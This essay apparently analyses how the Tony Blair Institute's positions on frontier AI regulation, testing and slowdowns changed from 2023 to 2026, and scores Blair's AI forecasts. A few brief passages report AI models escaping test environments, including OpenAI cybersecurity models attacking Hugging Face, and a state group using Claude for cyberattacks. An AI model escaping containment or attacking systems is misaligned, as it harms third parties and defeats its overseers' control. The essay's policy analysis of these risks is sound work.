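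The institute thought Parliament should make AISI independent by statute. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it thought was less effective because it never became independent as planned. But it opposed making AISI a regulator, because it thought companies would then trust AISI less. AISI would develop the testing methods, and outside firms would do much of the testing in a market for AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems.

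The paper also supports binding duties for large developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to assess the risks of their systems, define risks they would not accept, explain how they would stay within those limits, and decide in advance what to do if they could not. The paper treats these promises as the starting point for duties on risk management and reporting, with small developers exempt at first. It advises against copying them straight into an act of Parliament because the science was changing too quickly. Instead, it would leave the details to departments and expert bodies.

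The paper recommended including penalties in the bill and suggested that ministers could apply them until a regulator existed. But it also said that fines have little effect on companies, that Britain could hardly block a release worldwide, and that the lack of similar American rules was a reason not to regulate models yet. A minister could have used the paper to justify either legislating or waiting. This inconsistency is perhaps unsurprising, since some of the contributors worked for companies that the law would bind.

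Keeping AISI out of enforcement was consistent with Blair and Hague's earlier proposal, in which a regulator would work alongside Sentinel and draw on its expertise. But they wanted Britain to establish that regulator in the medium term, whereas the 2024 paper said only that one "may eventually be needed". The paper also dropped the coordinated slowdown, but it retained the option of delaying a model's release as a penalty.

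### From safety to the "techlash"

The Tony Blair Institute had urged governments to adopt AI throughout. A week before the 2023 Bletchley summit, it told leaders in *As the UK’s AI Safety Summit Approaches* to move early or be left behind. By 2025 it had also lowered its hopes for British influence over the technology. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports that Jakob Mökander, the first author of the 2024 paper, thought Britain had little chance of competing with America and China in developing AI and should try to lead in using it. If he is right, public reluctance to use AI is a serious strategic problem.

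TBI's polls suggest that the reluctance is real. In the 2025 survey of more than 3,700 adults, 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026), a July commentary, reports that 45 per cent saw AI as a risk to society and 16 per cent as an opportunity. This does not show that opinion got worse, because the 2025 figures are about the economy. On the economy, the commentary reports that people were still nearly twice as likely to see a risk as an opportunity, about the same ratio as in 2025.

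"Techlash" is TBI's word for public and political hostility to AI. The commentary attributes it largely to older worries about jobs, bills, online safety and the competence of governments, and criticises politicians who respond with moratoriums. The moratoriums it discusses are on data centres, such as the limits on new grid connections around Dublin and a proposed national ban in the United States, so a reader could agree with it and still support a pause in training frontier models. But the commentary does not include loss of control, which Blair and Hague had put on their list in 2023, among the public's concerns or TBI's own.

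TBI compares the techlash with the reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It argues that public anxiety and hasty political decisions contributed to decades of stagnation and deprived many countries of cheap, clean energy. In 2023, by contrast, Blair and Hague had cited nuclear technology as a case where international inspection helped keep a dangerous invention under control.

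The newer analogy, with nuclear power, is weaker than it looks. American orders for reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Where there was a backlash, it usually followed an accident. TBI notes that AI "has not had an equivalent moment". Anyone who wants AI to be widely adopted should therefore be especially keen to prevent such an accident, which is a reason for strict rules for frontier AI.

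TBI proposes more AI assurance as an alternative to moratoriums. Most of its examples are systems already used in hiring, health care, welfare and policing. Checking whether a benefits tool treats claimants fairly is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether a new frontier model could escape its developer's control.

### September 2026

TBI addressed frontier AI more directly in September, by which time newspapers were covering the argument about slowing its development. Koopman reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI then backed calls to "pace" development, as did other large developers. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted companies to move as fast as they safely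 could.

TBI presented its call for more independent testing as a middle course between leaving AI companies unchecked and sharply slowing AI development. *AI-Assurance Ecosystems*, a paper listed in TBI's *Shaping policy & debate*, probably sets out the details. Its subtitle gives the aim as "confident adoption of safe AI".

By then the industry was also moving towards outside testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Blair and Hague had asked for more than companies were offering in 2023, but by 2026 TBI was asking for something the largest companies were already discussing. It was also warier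 of restraint than some of the people who ran those companies.

TBI's July commentary fairly points out that Britain cannot slow frontier AI development by itself, because development will continue whatever any one country decides. Blair and Hague knew this in 2023, but they concluded that Britain should seek international rules. TBI now responds to the same fact by recommending that each country adapt.

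There are also doubts about how much testing can do. Asked about Coxon's warning, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the risks had grown and countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). AISI wrote in October that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. A test just before release would come too late for those risks. CEPA gives the example of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, which escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These accounts suggest that a larger testing system would have to include testing inside the laboratories, though none of them was a reply to TBI.

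### Why the position moved

New evidence does not explain the change well. In 2024 the position paper could reasonably say that current models posed limited risks, which may have made a slowdown seem unnecessary. By 2026 AI agents had broken out of test environments, and AISI thought progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. If TBI had been following the evidence on loss of control, it should have moved back towards its 2023 position. The one relevant development that does fit the change is AISI's success, because TBI had less reason to propose a new testing body once Britain had a respected one.

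The change of authors explains more, at least for 2024. None of the 2024 paper's six authors was among the seven contributors named in the 2023 report, and a group that included company staff was unlikely to endorse a slowdown. But the change of authors can't explain everything, because Blair put his name to the 2023 report and also wrote for the September 2026 one.

Funding does not explain the timing of the change well, because Ellison's largest commitment apparently came before the 2023 report. Oracle builds data centres for AI, so it benefits if governments reject moratoriums on them, but TBI's general views would lead it to oppose moratoriums anyway. Companies that sell AI services also have an interest in testing. The newsletter writer tomsmilton (2026) notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Faculty, TBI's partner on the May 2024 blueprint, had worked on projects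 with AISI before Accenture bought Faculty for about $1bn. The 2023 report thanks two Faculty staff.

Politics best explains the change. Blair and Hague wrote as Sunak was preparing a safety summit, and the 2024 paper responded to a bill that Labour was drafting. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how governments then shifted their focus from risk to opportunity, most visibly at the Paris summit of February 2025. That same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. An organisation that advises governments tends to propose what they might accept. When safety returned to the headlines in September 2026, TBI gave testing more prominence. But it did not revive the idea of a slowdown, probably more because of Blair's long-standing belief that countries must adapt to technology than because of the political mood.

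### The powers Britain still lacks

The AI bill that TBI tried to shape in 2024 has not become law. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the cross-party MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps.

No law defines which harms and risks are unacceptable. The government has no statutory power to demand access to a model, and there is no system for independently verifying companies' safety claims. Controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models are inadequate. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report serious incidents afterwards, and ministers lack the power to halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, which anyone can download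 and keep. There are also gaps in liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

TBI's publications have touched on most of these at some point. Blair and Hague raised legal access to models and the reporting of large training runs. The 2024 paper covered incident reporting, whistleblowers and delays to release. The independent testing called for in September 2026 would mainly help with verification, but without a right of access, testers would still depend on companies' permission.

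The committee shares TBI's main premise that people will not use AI they do not trust and that Britain could sell assurance abroad. But it concludes that trust requires both testing and laws, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

The government disagrees, and on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology developed overseas. The 2024 position paper had made a related point, that restricting models only in Britain would do little for safety. It is a good argument against relying on British law alone, but a weaker one against requiring incident reports or protecting whistleblowers.

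The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety and is taking evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and stresses that the United States and China would have to take part. Blair and Hague similarly urged Britain in 2023 to pursue a UN treaty and negotiate directly with China.

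## What did Blair predict about AI, and how have the predictions fared?

On 26 June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Tony Blair*, an interview whose full title ends with "AI's 1914 Moment". Patel made the comparison to 1914 in a question, and Blair answered without using the phrase. Blair agreed that an AI crisis could happen, and he thought governments would handle it badly.

Most of Blair's forecasts about AI give a direction but no date or number. Many have held up so far, partly because several described changes that had already begun. TBI relies most on his forecast that countries slow to adopt AI will fall behind, which is also one of the hardest to check.

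### The July 1914 question

In late June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne. European governments reacted in ways that did far more damage than the assassination. They spent July issuing ultimatums and mobilising armies, partly because each feared that its rivals would be ready first, and by 4 August five great powers were at war.

Patel asked what would happen if an AI system escaped, or if somebody used AI to make a bioweapon. He said people in the industry thought a crisis like this was plausible within a few years, "though potentially unlikely". He also asked whether governments would have the technical competence to respond, and whether the news would start a race between the West and China.

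"Right now, definitely not," Blair replied, and the rest of his answer shows that he was talking about leaders' competence. He said such a crisis was possible "at some point", and that if it came now, leaders "wouldn't know where to begin". He blamed a lack of contact between politicians, who feared technologists, and technologists, who thought politicians got in the way. He did not answer the question about a race. Instead, he told Patel to leave aside "America, China, all the rest of it" and talked about how much AI would change society. That is a large omission, because the race between governments made July 1914 a catastrophe.

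When Patel pressed him, Blair said that leaders in an AI crisis would "absolutely depend" on developers to tell them what the choices were, and elected politicians would then choose. This is sensible unless the developer is part of the problem, because a company whose model has escaped knows the most about what happened but also has the most reason to play it down. Blair did not mention his own proposal for Sentinel, or the AI Safety Institute, which was already testing models by June 2024.

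### Does Covid support the forecast?

Patel cited Covid as evidence. He argued that governments had health agencies and knew how to use vaccines, yet made many of the same mistakes, and that an AI crisis would be technically harder. Blair was more sympathetic to the governments. He said Covid was worse than flu but "wasn't the bubonic plague", so leaders had a difficult choice about how much to shut down, and they weren't sure where to go for advice. He thought the countries that handed vaccine production to private companies had done best.

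The comparison supports only part of the conclusion. Covid shows that a government can have an agency for a problem and still respond badly, but governments behaved less alike than Patel suggested. Blair contrasted Sweden, which let the disease spread with few restrictions, with China, which locked down and then could not change course when the Omicron variant arrived. Governments and companies also got vaccines into use within a year. The pandemic lasted long enough to give governments time to correct early mistakes. An escaped AI system might leave them only days, so it may be harder to handle than Covid was.

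Blair's lesson from Covid about private companies is harder to apply to AI. Vaccine makers profited by helping to end the pandemic, and scientists anywhere could study the virus. In an AI crisis, the company with the best information might have caused it, and outsiders might have no access to its model. Covid is a better argument for governments hiring their own experts before a crisis starts.

### What governments did in 2026

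The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary scheme giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in October that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

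Blair's answer no longer describes Washington well, because American officials found and used a legal power that could stop a company. It is harder to say whether they used it wisely, since a 19-day withdrawal does not show that the models were too dangerous to leave on sale. The episode also involved only one government and its own companies, so it does little to answer Patel's question about a race.

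Britain is closer to what Blair described. It has plenty of technical expertise in AISI, but the Commons business committee found in November that ministers still lack the power to halt a deployment. On 30 November Andy Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). The same day Liz Kendall, whom Starmer had made technology secretary in 2025, wrote that AI had not so far been a top priority for government (Kendall, 2026, *Prepare or decline*). Blair had told Patel that he was constantly urging Labour not to treat the technology as "an afterthought", and if Kendall is right, Labour did not take enough notice.

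### A million times more computing power

The most precise AI forecast with Blair's name on it is in the June 2023 report. Blair and Hague wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling roughly every six months. They projected a million-fold increase in a decade, the result of 20 doublings, but added that this rate was "unlikely to fully hold". They noted that even if the computing power available for the same money doubled only every two years, the same models would become 32 times cheaper to train over the decade.

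The rate held for at least the first two years. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is roughly a 24-fold increase in 28 months, compared with the 25-fold increase Blair and Hague's rate would give.

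One of the report's own examples implies slower growth. Blair and Hague say that GPT-4 used about 200 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. A 200-fold rise in seven years is a doubling every 11 months, or only about 2,000-fold in a decade. Epoch's trend is probably more reliable than the AlphaGo comparison because it covers far more models.

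Cost is the most likely obstacle to a millionfold increase in computing power. Suppose a training run cost $100m in 2023 and computing became 32 times cheaper by 2033. A run a million times larger would then cost just over $3 trillion, not far short of Britain's annual GDP. Blair and Hague's caveat therefore looks more likely to prove right than their headline figure. Even a millionfold increase in computing power would not make a model a million times more capable.

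### Doctors, wars and cyberattacks

Blair made several broader forecasts in the Patel interview and in his book *On Leadership*, published in September 2024. He returned to the subject in *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future* (Blair, 2026), an essay published in May, and answered its critics days later in *The Future Demands a Radical Response* (Blair, 2026). The May essay gives a date for one forecast, that Britain could be spending more on incapacity and disability benefits than on defence by 2030, but that forecast is not about AI.

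| Forecast | Year | Kind | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training doubles every six months | 2023 | Measurable | Held until at least mid-2025 |
| Governments are not ready for an AI crisis | 2024 | Dated ("right now") | Probably right then, less so now in America |
| A hundredfold more "goal shots" at new medicines | 2024 | Measurable, but no deadline | No sign of it in approvals |
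| AI doctors and tutors "in time" | 2024 | Directional | Begun |
| War fought in a completely different way | 2024 | Directional | Largely right |
| Potentially devastating cyber threats | 2024 and 2026 | Directional | Threat has grown |
| America and China, later India, far ahead of everyone else | 2026 | Directional | India still a long way behind |
| Countries slow to adopt AI fall behind | 2026 | Directional | Too early to tell |
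| AI "will change everything" | 2026 | Too vague | Cannot be scored |
| AI could make society fairer or more unequal | 2026 | Too vague | Cannot be wrong |

Blair's forecast of AI tutors was a safe one, because Khan Academy, an education charity that works with TBI, had launched one more than a year before the interview. AI doctors are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. Neither system replaces a teacher or a doctor, and Blair had not said they would. He wanted AI to take over work such as writing up notes and planning lessons, so staff could concentrate on patients and pupils.

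He was much bolder about drugs. According to Med-Tech News, *On Leadership* predicts that medicines could reach the market at "almost infinitely greater scale and speed", because AI would identify promising ones much earlier and speed up trials. AI can propose more candidates, but companies still have to test each drug on patients, often for years, and the American regulator was still approving roughly 50 new medicines a year in 2025.

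Blair also expects AI to change the work of government. He told McKinsey's Raju Narisetti that as AI improved, it would help governments reform planning and automate payments (Narisetti, *Author Talks*). In June 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool built on Google's Gemini model that turns old planning documents and maps into usable data. Extract is useful, but it falls far short of reforming the planning system. The Irish Times (2024) considered Blair's book strongest on technology, but the claim it highlighted, that AI will offer "unprecedented solutions to our most acute challenges", is hard to check.

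On war, Blair pointed to Ukraine, where drones had already changed the fighting by 2024. He was right about the change, and Britain's defence review of June 2025 gave drones and AI a central place. But his phrase "completely different" was too strong, because soldiers in Ukraine also fight from trenches and rely on artillery.

His warnings about cyberattacks have come to look more plausible. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. In 2026 OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face. Blair's essay of May 2026 warns that "quite soon" someone in their front room could bring down vital national infrastructure. These cases do not prove him right, because a lone amateur has neither a state's staff nor OpenAI's computers, but they make the warning reasonable.

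### China and the new order

Blair told Patel that the West needed to keep its "military and technological superiority" over China while leaving room for cooperation. He did not believe in trying to "constrain or contain" the country. This is advice more than a forecast, and its two parts are hard to combine. America has tried to keep its lead in AI partly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which the Chinese government regards as containment. Blair does not explain how he would keep the lead without such measures. In late 2026 American companies still had the strongest models, but the best Chinese ones were only months behind.

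In the May 2026 essay he predicts a "G2/3", with America and China joined "in time" by India and everybody else far behind. The ranking of America and China is hardly controversial, so the main test of the forecast is whether India joins them. That will take a long time to judge, because India's economy was still smaller than Germany's in 2025.

### Do slow countries fall behind?

Blair's largest claim, made in the May essay, is that governments that understand AI "will see their countries prosper; those which don't, won't". He also writes that without radical change Britain will continue its "long slide". The Tony Blair Institute argued in July that countries that fail to adapt would face disadvantages in productivity, competitiveness and state capacity that compound over time. In September, Koopman reports, Blair added that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it".

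Historical evidence partly supports him. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that differences in how early countries adopted them accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. That is a large effect, though other causes could still explain much of the variation. On average, countries in the sample adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, so 2026 is too early to expect visible results from AI.

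Being late does not always lead to lasting decline, as one of Blair's own examples shows. He told Patel that South Korea was as poor as Sierra Leone in the 1960s and is now among the world's leading countries. It caught up by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Blair also advises poorer countries not to copy Western public services, because they can build better ones from the start. If they can, being late has some advantages, and the disadvantage need not compound.

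His evidence for British decline is weaker still. In his reply to critics, he says that average British wages were around 30 per cent higher than American ones on the day he left office and are now around 30 per cent lower. Much of that swing comes from the exchange rate, because the pound was worth about $2 in June 2007 and had lost about a third of that value by 2025. Adjusted for prices, American wages were already higher in 2007. Most of Britain's poor wage growth also came before the current AI boom, so slow adoption of AI cannot have caused it.

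### Is it hype?

In a July 2024 column reprinted in the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion accused Blair of going "full throttle into keeping the hype alive" when businesses were struggling to find uses for AI. She called AI's image as an all-purpose solution a "mirage" and thought that improvements to government would take "perhaps a decade or so initially". The "mirage" judgement has aged badly, since by late 2026 AI systems could complete long software projects and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But her decade is about as long as the two parliamentary terms that TBI itself allowed for a rollout, so she and TBI disagreed less about the timetable for government than her column suggests.

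Newer critics say Blair doesn't understand the technology. James Ball, in *Dear Tony Blair*, calls his grasp of AI "superficial at best" and thinks he has absorbed the enthusiasm of the tech leaders he mixes with. Blair replied that tech donors had not bought his institute's views, and described what he was learning about AI as "blowing my mind". Ball has a point, because Blair rarely explains how AI would produce the changes he predicts. His forecasts were also common in Silicon Valley in 2024, though that doesn't make them wrong.

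Some of Blair's opponents share his view of AI's importance. Wes Streeting, then a contender for the Labour leadership, rejected Blair's remedies in *Blair wants to leave our future to the markets* (2026), but agreed that AI would change life as profoundly as steam power or electricity. Agreement among politicians is weak evidence about a technology. Jason Walsh's *Shoehorning AI into politics is the worst idea imaginable* (2026) describes the pressure politicians feel to spread AI as a "self-generated hallucination".

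The economic benefits of steam, like those of the electric motor, came slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity until well into the nineteenth century, decades after James Watt improved the engine. Blair expects AI to work "in dramatically faster time", and he may be right, but the Industrial Revolution is not evidence for that forecast.

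Galanos, Duarte and Martins (2026), in *The AI 'Revolution' is Not a People's Revolution*, object to the word "revolution", which they count at least seven times in the May essay. They describe a pattern in which politicians call a technology a revolution, link it to a public good such as the NHS, conclude that speed matters most, and treat dissent as obstruction. They are wrong that Blair ignores social justice, since the essay presents AI as a route to it. But he writes that there is "no point in debating" whether the revolution is good or bad, which fits their pattern well.

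Blair replies that people misread him in the same way on globalisation. He had said that nobody could stop it, and they took him to mean that governments had no choices, whereas he thinks making those choices is "the purpose of policy". His reply is fair on public services, because a government can decide how its hospitals use AI. It is less convincing on frontier AI, where a few companies decide what to build and the US government has shown that it can make one of them withdraw a model.
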